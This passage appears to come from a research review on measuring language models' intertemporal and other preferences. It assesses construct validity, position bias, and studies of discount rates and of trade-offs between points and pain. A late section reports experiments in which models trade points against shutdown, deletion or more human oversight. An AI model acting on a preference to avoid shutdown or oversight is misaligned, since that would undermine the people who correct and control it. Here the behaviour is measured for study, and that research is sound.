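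Fish and colleagues conclude from the high competency and reliability scores that the models have coherent intertemporal preferences. However, a spreadsheet that compared every offer with a 5% savings account would get a reliability of almost exactly 1, though it has no preferences. GPT-5's reliability of 0.98 shows only that its recommendations are consistent, which is useful to know about an adviser.

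Developers may also be able to choose the default. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that training an open-weight model further towards preset levels of risk aversion produced choices that closely matched those levels. If the same works for patience, a developer could decide how strongly a model's advice favours the future. Users would then have more reason to care whether the default suited their circumstances than whether it reflected a preference of the model.

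The elicited rate is still hard to measure when it is treated only as a tendency in the model's advice. Fish and colleagues regard their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether the percentages would hold in other situations. The advice also has to be consistent, since advising a user to wait for $106 but not for $107 is an error regardless of any preference the model may have.

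## What construct validity requires and whether choices follow discounting theory

The four views make different predictions about whether a model's choices respond systematically to amount and delay, whether different questions give the same discount rate, whether an elicited rate matches the model's actions, and whether something inside the model causes it.

| | A preference of the model | An imitation of people | A number with nothing behind it | A tendency in advice |
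|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to amount and delay | Steady, whatever the labels and order | About as steady as people's | Erratic, or driven by labels and order | Steady in a competent adviser |
| Other question formats | Similar rates | Rates differ where people's do | Rates follow the format | Similar rates for users in the same situation |
| Actions | Similar patience in the model's own tasks | Similar patience only while in character | No connection | Similar patience when acting for a user |
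| Internal cause | A state that weighs rewards against delay | A representation of the character or the typical respondent | None in particular | A representation of the user's interests or of an interest rate |

The entries for the sceptical view describe what we should expect if the elicited rate comes mainly from how the question is laid out. But a sceptic who thinks that a text-only model has nothing to discount could accept perfectly regular answers and attribute them to a rule the model has learned.

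Answers that vary with amount and delay as discounting theory predicts therefore don't show which view is right. Answers that violate the theory are more informative. If a model becomes more willing to wait as the wait gets longer, no discount rate describes its choices, so there is little point in asking whose rate it is.

### Two accounts of construct validity

No single outside standard defines patience. Saving also depends on income, and smoking depends on much besides how people weigh the future. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how researchers can still support the claim that a test measures such a property. They call it a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

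The researcher has to state a network of predicted relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. It gives the construct its meaning by connecting it to observable things and to other constructs. In their hypothetical example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less efficiently after a painful electric shock. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to the students' career aims. The correlations are 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the effect of the shock, and close to zero with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

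One failed prediction doesn't show whether the test, the comparison measure or the theory is at fault. But Cronbach and Meehl hold that if the predictions keep failing, nobody can keep claiming that the test reflects the construct.

They also treat validity as a matter of degree. Part of a score can come from a response set, a habit of answering that is unrelated to the construct. In one test of spatial ability, for example, some people tended to mark many figures as similar. If such a habit accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, the ability can account for at most 70%. A model's habit of choosing whichever option comes first would limit the validity of its discount rate in the same way.

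Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue for a simpler condition. A test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the property and the scores is not enough. Height correlates with vocabulary among children, but a tape measure isn't a valid vocabulary test, because learning more words doesn't make a child taller.

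In people, discount rates have some of the relations a network for patience would predict. They are fairly stable over months, higher among people dependent on heroin, and weakly related to wealth and smoking. Borsboom and colleagues' condition is harder to check. Because of the arbitrage problem, two equally patient people could have different discount rates if their banks charge different interest.

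A language model has no savings or tobacco habit to compare with its discount rate, so researchers need other evidence. This can include how its choices change with amount and delay, the rates elicited by other question formats, and its actions as an agent.

On the causal account, the test's validity depends on which property the researcher claims it measures. The spreadsheet from the discussion of advice compares every offer with a savings account paying 5%. That rate exists, and changing it changes the answers, so a discounting questionnaire is a valid measure of the spreadsheet's interest rate, but not of its patience, because a spreadsheet has none. An elicited rate could likewise be a valid measure of a model's advice without being a valid measure of its preferences.

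The sceptic's objection is also stronger on the causal account, because if a text-only model has no patience, no pattern of correlations can make a test of its patience valid. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, by contrast, a construct gets its meaning from its network, so a researcher could define a model's patience by how the model ranks dated outcomes for other people, without mentioning benefits to the model.

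### Validity when the respondent never pays

Economists have a similar problem when they value a clean river. They ask people whether they would pay a certain tax for it, but have no market price to check the answers against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that the standards economists developed for judging such answers can also be used on language models. The table adapts their list of standards to discount rates.

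| Concept | What it requires of a survey of people | Counterpart for a model's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | A clear and credible description of the choice | The prompt really poses a choice about delay, and the model isn't recalling a published questionnaire |
| Theoretical validity | Answers that move as theory predicts | More later choices as the amount rises, fewer as the delay grows |
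| Convergent validity | Agreement between different measures | The same rate from price lists, single choices and open questions |
| Criterion validity | Agreement between stated values and real payments | Agreement between what the model says and what it does as an agent |
| Reliability | The same answer on repetition | The same rate across repetitions and versions of the model |
| Incentive compatibility | A format that rewards truthful answers | A prompt that doesn't encourage the model to tell users what they want to hear |
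| Consequentiality | Respondents who believe the survey matters | The same answers when the model believes the stakes are real |

Theoretical validity applies unchanged to language models, and Alexander and Kling think validity assessments depend mostly on it. A researcher can test it without a true answer to compare against, using only predictions about what should and should not change an answer.

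Criterion validity, incentive compatibility and consequentiality have no direct counterpart for a text-only model, because they assume a respondent with something at stake, and the model never pays or receives anything. Alexander and Kling therefore treat all three as open questions about how models behave. Researchers could test, for example, whether a model's answers change when they tell it that someone will act on its advice.

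Researchers have given convergent validity little attention. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) counts four kinds of instrument across five published studies of AI preferences, and notes that researchers have checked each kind only against itself. Reliability is easy to measure within one version of a model, because a researcher can repeat a question as often as they like, but it is harder to establish across versions. Alexander and Kling could reach their two newest models only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the survey may be questioning a different model.

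### Why incoherent advice is an error

In Alexander and Kling's survey, models act as advisers to a household, not as respondents. A person who would pay less for a larger improvement than for a smaller one may simply find the question hard, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, whatever the household cares about. In this setting, theoretical validity is therefore a standard the advice ought to meet, as well as a description of how people choose when they are consistent.

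The same reasoning applies to delay. Advising someone to wait for $106 but not for $107 is an error, whatever the model prefers. If the rate is supposed to be the model's own preference, such a pair of answers is evidence against a stable preference. On the advisory view, the model's advice still shows a tendency, but it is bad advice.

### A water-quality survey of six models

Alexander and Kling used Vossler and colleagues' 2023 survey of households in three American river basins. Each question describes an improvement in water quality and a yearly tax that would pay for it over five years. The model can reason freely but must end with a yes or no vote. Alexander and Kling combined three improvements with three regions, ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year, and three household incomes. With ten repetitions for each of six models, this produced 16,200 votes.

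The most basic prediction is that yes votes become rarer as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times on the questions about single watersheds, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. The yes votes of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the six models, fell as predicted, to 0% and 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was somewhere else, but voted yes almost regardless of the tax when it was the household's own.

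Another prediction is that the same improvement should be worth at least as much across the survey's full region as in the household's watershed alone, because the region contained the watershed and was about 25 times larger. Sonnet 5 and Terra matched this prediction in every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. The votes of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o implied a lower value for the region than for the watershed in five of eight comparisons. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that the household should pay up to $1,620 a year for the watershed but only $919 for the region.

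Some of the flat responses to price may come from the layout. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling had not yet tried the reverse order. A bias towards yes, or towards the last option, could produce yes votes at every price.

A model can also pass some tests by giving the same answer every time. If it votes yes at every price, it never values a larger improvement below a smaller one, but its votes don't show what either is worth. Discounting tests have the same weakness, because a model that always chooses the later reward never violates a prediction about amount or delay.

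Alexander and Kling stress that a model can be coherent without being correct. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's about six times. A model could pass the tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced with distance, and the tests can't distinguish this from weighing the benefits of each policy. A model could likewise pass tests of discounting by applying a rule such as "wait for anything above 5%".

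### What discounting theory predicts

The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions disagree about how fast value falls, but under all three a later payment is worth more if it is larger and less if it is further away. A random utility model adds noise without changing either direction. Researchers can therefore test three predictions without knowing the discount rate or which function is right:

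- If the later amount rises and nothing else changes, the respondent should choose it at least as often as before.
- If the delay grows and nothing else changes, the respondent should choose the later amount no more often than before.
- Swapping the order of the options, or relabelling them, should make no difference, because order and labels don't appear in any discount function.

Researchers often combine the first two predictions by looking at the premium, r, which is the extra money as a fraction of the sooner amount. Suppose the sooner payment is immediate. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent when the sooner amount equals the later amount divided by 1 + kD, which means that

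r = kD

Someone with a k of 0.01 needs 30% more to wait 30 days and 90% more to wait 90 days. On a graph of premium against delay, the line of indifference slopes upwards. The exponential function gives a curve that also slopes upwards.

A single summary number can hide violations of these predictions. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* estimates how many times larger a later sum has to be before Qwen3-32B is indifferent, using multiples from 1 to 100. For each delay, the estimate is

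m* = 100^a

where a is the share of that range, measured on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. The researchers chose an average of this kind partly because the model's choices can move the wrong way in places as the later sum grows. If the model takes the money now for multiples below 10 and waits for anything above, m* is 10. If it did the opposite, waiting for small increases and refusing large ones, m* would also be 10. The *EconEvals* reliability score would reveal the difference, because it measures how closely the choices follow a clean switch.

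### Choices that slope the wrong way

*Sparks of Rationality* tests the predictions about money and delay directly. Some of its questions offer a smaller sum today or $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. Others use pairs such as $20 and $25, with dates up to six weeks away. The researchers summarise each model's choices with the formula

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_d × d + b_r × r)))

Here d is the extra delay in days, r is the premium, and b₀, b_d and b_r are numbers fitted to the choices. Discounting requires b_r to be positive and b_d negative. The model is indifferent when b₀ + b_d × d + b_r × r equals zero, so the indifference line has slope −b_d/b_r. When the sooner payment is immediate and b₀ is zero, this slope is the k of a hyperbolic chooser. For example, if b_r is 5 and b_d is −0.05, k is 0.01.

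If b_d is positive, the line slopes downwards. For example, if b₀ is −2, b_r is 5 and b_d is 0.02, a model would need a premium of 36% to wait 10 days but only 16% to wait 60 days, and no positive discount rate fits such choices.

Qwen3-4B has a line that slopes downwards, even when the model reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, most clearly shows the pattern that discounting predicts. Its line slopes upwards with and without reasoning, but reasoning changes the line and therefore the implied discount rate. The experiment also covers Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one of which reasons before answering. Most of the models tested lack the predicted pattern.

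Qwen3-4B failed on delayed payments even though it could compare sums of money in other choices. When it could reason about a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, its answers switched sharply where the gamble's average payout overtook the certain sum. That average can be calculated from the gamble's terms alone, since a 40% chance of $50 is worth $20 on average. To value a delayed payment, the model has to supply a discount rate, and Qwen3-4B's answers show no sign of one, although the prompt included an instruction to choose by "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait".

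The design has some weaknesses. In part of the question set, the delays rotate through the list of amounts, so each delay appears with only some of them, which makes the effects of delay and money harder to separate. The formula also allows the probability only to rise or only to fall along each axis. But Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with the same questions and formula, so these weaknesses don't make a result that follows discounting theory impossible.

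These models are small, and their results provide little evidence about stronger ones, but the results show that a language model can give fluent answers to questions about delayed money without discounting in any recognisable way. GPT-3.5 is another example, as its answers hardly changed when the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%.

### Consistent rankings and a bias towards one position

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests more precisely how labels and position influence choices, though with investments instead of delays. Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected return and risk, and the model must reply with a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers record the logits of the tokens "A" and "B" and treat them as utilities, relying on the match between token sampling and the random utility model described earlier.

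In experiments, researchers have to infer people's utilities from many choices, but they can read an open-weight model's logits after running it once. For the five closed models, they mostly estimate the logits from repeated answers.

If the logits reflect preferences, they should behave as utilities across different prompts. In one test of this, all 12 models favoured a portfolio every time it had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The table shows the results of three other tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

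| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
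| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The models rank portfolios consistently, but most have a strong bias when the two options are the same. GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means that one letter got more than 99% of the probability on average, although both letters stood for the same portfolio. Every open-weight model except Gemma 4 tended to favour the first option. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two over the other. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

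The good scores partly depend on a correction for this bias. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose the logit for "A" is 3 higher than the logit for "B", but 1 lower after the portfolios change places. Half the difference is (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, which is the part due to the portfolios. The remaining 1 is the bias toward the letter A or the first position. The correction works well if the bias is the same in both orders, but a user who asks a question once gets the uncorrected answer.

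The researchers point out that a bias toward one of two identical portfolios costs the user nothing. But such a bias can change a measured discount rate, because the rate depends on choices between nearly equal options.

Suppose a model discounts with a k of 0.006 per day, a dollar of present value adds 0.1 to a logit, and the option that comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. The bonus is then worth $5. If the offer is $55 today or a larger sum in 61 days, and the $55 comes first, the model will wait only if the later sum is at least about $82, which is worth $60 today. If the later sum comes first, the model will wait for about $68. A researcher who used only one order would calculate a k of 0.0080 with the $55 first, or 0.0040 with the later sum first.

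### A choice with a deadline

Most choices about delayed money have no right answer, because the best option depends on how patient the chooser is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave such a choice a right answer by adding a deadline. They offered models either $20,000 in six months or $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon within which the outcome would count. If the horizon is two years, the ten-year payment comes too late, so even a patient chooser should take the $20,000.

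Each prompt gave one of nine horizons, from one month to 50 years, or no horizon. Combining these ten conditions with the three larger sums, eight ways of framing the decision, two styles of label and both orders of the options made 960 prompts for each of 30 models. The coherence score is the share of choices for the $20,000 when the horizon was one, two or five years. Only this payment, due in six months, could arrive within those horizons.

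Several models from leading developers scored between 95% and 100%, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3. Most open-weight models with around 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
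| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues study in most detail, chose the undeliverable payment about half the time. This reflects the order of the options rather than uncertainty, because the model mostly chose whichever came first. When the horizon was two years, it never chose the same payment in both orders, and at one and five years it did so for only 6% of the pairs. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

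Qwen3-4B, an earlier version that answered without reasoning here, failed in a different way. It became more likely to choose the ten-year payment as the horizon grew from one year to five, even though the money would arrive after either horizon had ended.

A model must pass this test before its discount rate can be interpreted. A payment that arrives too late to count is worth nothing under any discount function, so a model that chooses it half the time isn't using the dates as a discounter would. But the right answer is the same at every discount rate, so passing doesn't show what the model's rate is, or whether it has one.

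A model could also pass by following a simple rule. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models take the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years. They cite two findings: these models' choices change suddenly at ten years, and the smaller Claude models start to choose by the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years.

The evidence that Opus 4.7 follows a fixed rule is weak. The larger payment always arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that worked out which payments could arrive in time would switch at ten years too. Opus 4.7 also remained consistent at the longer horizons. Moving the larger payment to three years would separate the two explanations, since a model that checks the dates would switch at three years and a model with a fixed rule would still switch at ten.

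The prompts without a horizon come closer to an ordinary discounting question. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns a return of about 18% a year, and choosing $500,000 earns about 40%. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or $500,000, as discounting theory would predict. Qwen3-4B chose it at least 97% of the time at every amount. A chooser with a yearly discount rate below 18% should accept all three offers, so nearly constant answers are no evidence against discounting here, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe most models as insensitive to the reward. The test would have been better if it had included smaller later payments.

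The order of the options had a much larger effect on some models than the amount did:

| Model | Chose the ten-year payment when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect coherence score when the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years. With no deadline, it usually took whichever option came second. Averaged over the two orders, it chose the ten-year payment 55% of the time, but this figure mostly reflects the order of the options rather than moderate patience. A model can therefore handle deadlines correctly without having a stable way of trading money against time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed the deadline test but still had a stable default, favouring the ten-year payment in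 both orders.

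## Whether a different question gives the same rate

Rios-Sialer and colleagues come closest to testing whether different instruments agree on discount rates (convergent validity). They gave two models the 27 Kirby items as printed, then repeated each item with varying amounts.

### Kirby scores for language models

The table shows the scores on the printed items, which the models answered in one word. The last column gives the share of answers that fit the estimated k.

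| Respondent | k per day | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as an ordinary adult | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B as an ordinary adult | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Kirby's drug-free group | 0.013 | 96% |
| Kirby's heroin-dependent group | 0.025 | 94% |

Claude's and Gemini's discount rates (k) are about an eighth of the drug-free group's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that people discount the future several times more steeply than language models do, but they don't name the model versions they tested.

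For the Qwen models, the baseline is also a human character, the 35-year-old with a stable job. The heroin user was 36, had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment, like the average participant in Kirby's heroin group. This persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, while the two groups of people differed by a factor of 1.9. The imitation view predicts a difference in this direction, but it doesn't explain why both levels are so low. A few changed answers out of 27 could also produce a shift of this size.

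Three of the models have exactly the same score, 0.0016. This isn't very surprising, because anyone who takes the money today at the three lowest of the questionnaire's nine levels of k, and waits at the other six, gets that score.

A model could even get this score while ignoring the delay. The extra money offered for waiting rises with k, from 2% or 3% at the questionnaire's lowest level to about 174% at its highest. It is at most 14% at the three lowest levels and at least 20% at the other six. A model that waited for any sum at least 15% larger, however long the wait, would therefore score 0.0016 with perfect consistency. Its indifference points, however, would give a k of 0.15/7, or 0.021, for a seven-day delay and 0.0008 for a 186-day delay. There is no evidence that Claude or Gemini follows such a rule, but their Kirby scores can't rule it out.

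### The same items with changing amounts

The search for the amount at which each answer flipped went up to 20 times the immediate sum. A model with a single k would flip at that k on every item. The table shows how many of the 27 items had a flip and the median k at those flips, first for one-word answers and then for answers with brief reasoning.

| Model and persona | Flips, one word | Median k | Flips, reasoning | Median k |
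|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 26 | 0.018 | 10 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 8 | 0.057 | 12 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 | 0.002 | 13 | 0.012 |

For the ordinary adult persona answering in one word, the median rate from the search is about seven times the questionnaire score in the 4B model and about 36 times in the 8B model. Both methods used the same model, persona and delays, and decoding was greedy, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The ranking of the two models also changes, with the 8B model more patient on the questionnaire and the 4B model more patient in the search.

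The medians should be read with some caution because they exclude items with no flip. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing flip as extreme impatience, meaning that the model refused even 20 times the immediate sum. This can't be true of all 19 items on which the 8B model didn't flip. Its questionnaire score implies that it waited on at least 16 of the printed items, but it flipped on only eight, so it had already accepted the printed amount on at least eight of the 19. On those items, a missing flip more likely means that the model would wait for almost any delayed amount. The median of 0.057 comes from less than a third of the items and may describe the model badly.

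Reasoning made the 4B model flip on far fewer items and the 8B model flip on more. The 4B model flipped less because it favored immediate money so strongly. As the ordinary adult, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day, and explained that having the money immediately was useful. As a heroin user, the 8B model waited on 22 of the 27 printed items, explaining that delaying gratification might help its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

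Kirby's heroin-dependent participants were also in treatment, and they were less patient than the drug-free group. The 8B model seems to have reproduced what people write about recovery rather than how patients answer the questionnaire.

The written reasons didn't always match the choice. When answering as a heroin user, the 4B model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". Reasoning made GPT-4 more patient in Goli and Singh's experiment, so the effect of reasoning has no consistent direction across models. Changing only whether the model reasons first may change the discount rate.

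### More or less patient than which people?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found language models more patient than people, and Goli and Singh found GPT-4 less patient, but the two studies used different human benchmarks. Under the hyperbolic function, the discount rate over one year is 365 times the daily parameter k, which puts the figures on a common scale.

| Respondent | Discount rate over one year |
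|---|---|
| Danish field samples | 25% and 28% |
| Claude and Gemini, Kirby items | 58% |
| GPT-4, choices in dollars | 119% |
| Kirby's drug-free group | 475% |

All three models fall between the two human benchmarks. Had each team used the other's benchmark, each would have reached the opposite conclusion.

The one-year figures for the Kirby items are extrapolations, since the questionnaire's longest delay is 186 days. The yearly rate also depends heavily on the delay used to calculate it. With the drug-free group's k of 0.013, the compounded yearly rate is about 9,300% over a week, 1,000% over 186 days and 475% over a year. With Claude and Gemini's k of 0.0016, the rates over the same delays are 79%, 67% and 58%. So the drug-free group's yearly rate is over 100 times that of Claude and Gemini if the delay is a week, but eight times if it is a year.

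It is safer to compare the sums that respondents would accept after the same delay. Someone with a k of 0.0016 would accept $104.80 in 30 days instead of $100 today, and someone with a k of 0.013 would want $139. In the advice test by Fish and colleagues, the one-month rates of the six Claude models correspond to sums between about $100.50 and $101. Claude therefore seems to demand five to ten times as much extra money on the Kirby items as it does when advising a user. Some of this gap may come from different versions of Claude or from the smaller sums in the Kirby items. But an adviser using a 5% interest rate would wait on all 27 items, since the lowest return among them is nearly 6% a year.

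### Trading points against pain or deletion

Studies of other preferences of language models have also reached conflicting results. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine models play a text game. The model is told to score as many points as possible, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In one version, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, and in another, picking 2 also brings a moment of pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity of the pain or pleasure and looked for the level at which most answers switched away from 3. This level plays the same role as the indifference point on a price list.

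The prompts described the intensity with either a number from 1 to 10 or one of eight phrases, which ranged from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure. The table lists the four models that switched in at least one version.

| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
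| GPT-4o | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o mini | no | no | no | yes |

The scale mattered for other models too. Llama 3.1 405B became less likely to take the points as the pain rose on the numerical scale, but took them regardless of the pain when the prompt described it in words. Some models also seem to have misread the phrases. Cohere's Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating".

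Keeling and colleagues don't compare the switching levels on the two scales, because the scales have different numbers of steps. They also deny that a model whose trade-offs depend on the format must lack a detailed representation of pain or pleasure. In their view, a language model may have separate pockets of representation, and small details of the prompt may determine which of them affects the answer. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the model represents pain, but it also means there may be no single switching level to measure.

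*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used the same game with consequences that an AI system might face. In five versions, picking 3 could lead to less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. Eight models played all six versions, which gave 48 combinations of model and consequence, and each model answered 50 times at each of 11 intensity levels.

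A combination counted as coherent if intensity had a significant and at least medium-sized effect, and the share of answers never moved in the wrong direction. Of the 48 combinations, five (10.4%) were coherent, 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the larger models rank outcomes coherently.

The 10.4% is probably too pessimistic. How often GPT-4o took the points varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of the capability restrictions, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the decline wasn't steady. With 50 answers per level, chance could cause a small reversal. The "no trade-off" group also includes models that took the points every time, as Claude 4.1 Opus did when doing so meant a restriction on its capabilities. Constant answers can reflect coherent preferences, as when a person chooses to wait on every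 Kirby item.

Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether the models avoided deletion or shutdown only to earn points in later rounds. They repeated the game with a note that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive. The results did not fit a strategy of simply maximising points. The instruction to maximise points is still a problem for both studies, because a model that takes the points may just be following that instruction.

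### The task around the question

The surrounding task can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. But the models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and each model's own survival.

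The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Exchange rates, meaning the ratios of two outcomes' fitted utilities (for example, saving a life and receiving $1 million), changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This multiple ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

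Some of this is noise, since the largest of five imperfect estimates will always exceed the smallest. A companion experiment on attitudes to countries better shows how much context matters. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance.

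A discount factor is also an exchange rate between a dollar now and a dollar later. A model could prefer more money to less and sooner to later in every context, and still change how much extra it required for waiting. If k rose by a factor of 2.47, from 0.0016 to 0.0040, the discount rate over one year would rise from 58% to 144%. This is only an illustration, because none of the sums of money in the experiment had a date. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. If it changes the guess, that might be sensible on the advisory view.

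### Five instruments for the same 15 outcomes

These studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so their disagreement could come from any of the three. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, by Jason Hung, holds the models and outcomes fixed and varies the instrument. The experiment, from August 2026, covers eight models and 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered five times per outcome with each of five instruments:

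- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- the points game with intensity in numbers, in the wording of Mikaelson and colleagues
- the points game with intensity in words, after Keeling and colleagues
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would exchange one outcome for another
- a prediction by the model of its own forthcoming choice

Hung analyses the scores with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972. The theory treats each score as a sample from all the scores that other instruments and repetitions could have given, and splits the variance of the scores by source.

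| Source | Meaning | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An outcome scores high with every model and instrument | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | An outcome scores high with one instrument, whatever the model | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | A model favours an outcome with every instrument | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | A model favours an outcome only with certain instruments | 18.6% |
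| Repetition | The same model answers the same question differently | 31.1% |

The model × outcome row is the part that makes one model's preferences distinctive and survives a change of instrument. Write P for its variance, 0.0279, and I for the variance of the three-way row, 0.1963. The share of the model-specific variation that depends on the instrument is then

I / (P + I) = 0.1963 / 0.2242 = 87.6%

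The 87.6% figure describes only how models differ from one another, not how much of a model's preferences comes from the question. If every model disliked deletion equally with every instrument, that shared dislike would appear in the outcome row, not in P or I.

Noisy scores could make instruments seem to disagree even if they measured the same thing. To allow for this, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single set of preferences behind all five instruments. The same calculation gave 27.8% on average, and the result was at or below 36.5% in 95% of the simulated studies. The highest value was 44.2%, so noise alone is very unlikely to explain the observed 87.6%.

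The analysis also gives a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variance in a model's measured preferences would reappear with a fresh set of instruments and repetitions:

G = P / (P + I/n + E/(n × m))

E is the variance between repetitions (0.3279), n is the number of instruments, and m is the number of repetitions. With one instrument and one repetition, G is 0.051. With five of each, as in the experiment, G is 0.348. The table shows Hung's projections for other designs.

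| Instruments | 1 repetition | 5 repetitions | 10 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Psychologists conventionally want a G of at least 0.80 before they use a score to make decisions about an individual. Reaching that with five repetitions would take about 38 instruments. Repeating a single instrument helps very little, because even with infinitely many repetitions G could not rise above P/(P + I), which is 0.124.

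The instruments that agreed were similar to each other. Forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of those choices, and the two versions of the points game correlated at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical points game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that the negative correlation might come from a mistake in the direction of the verbal scale, but that mistake would not affect the correlation of 0.01.

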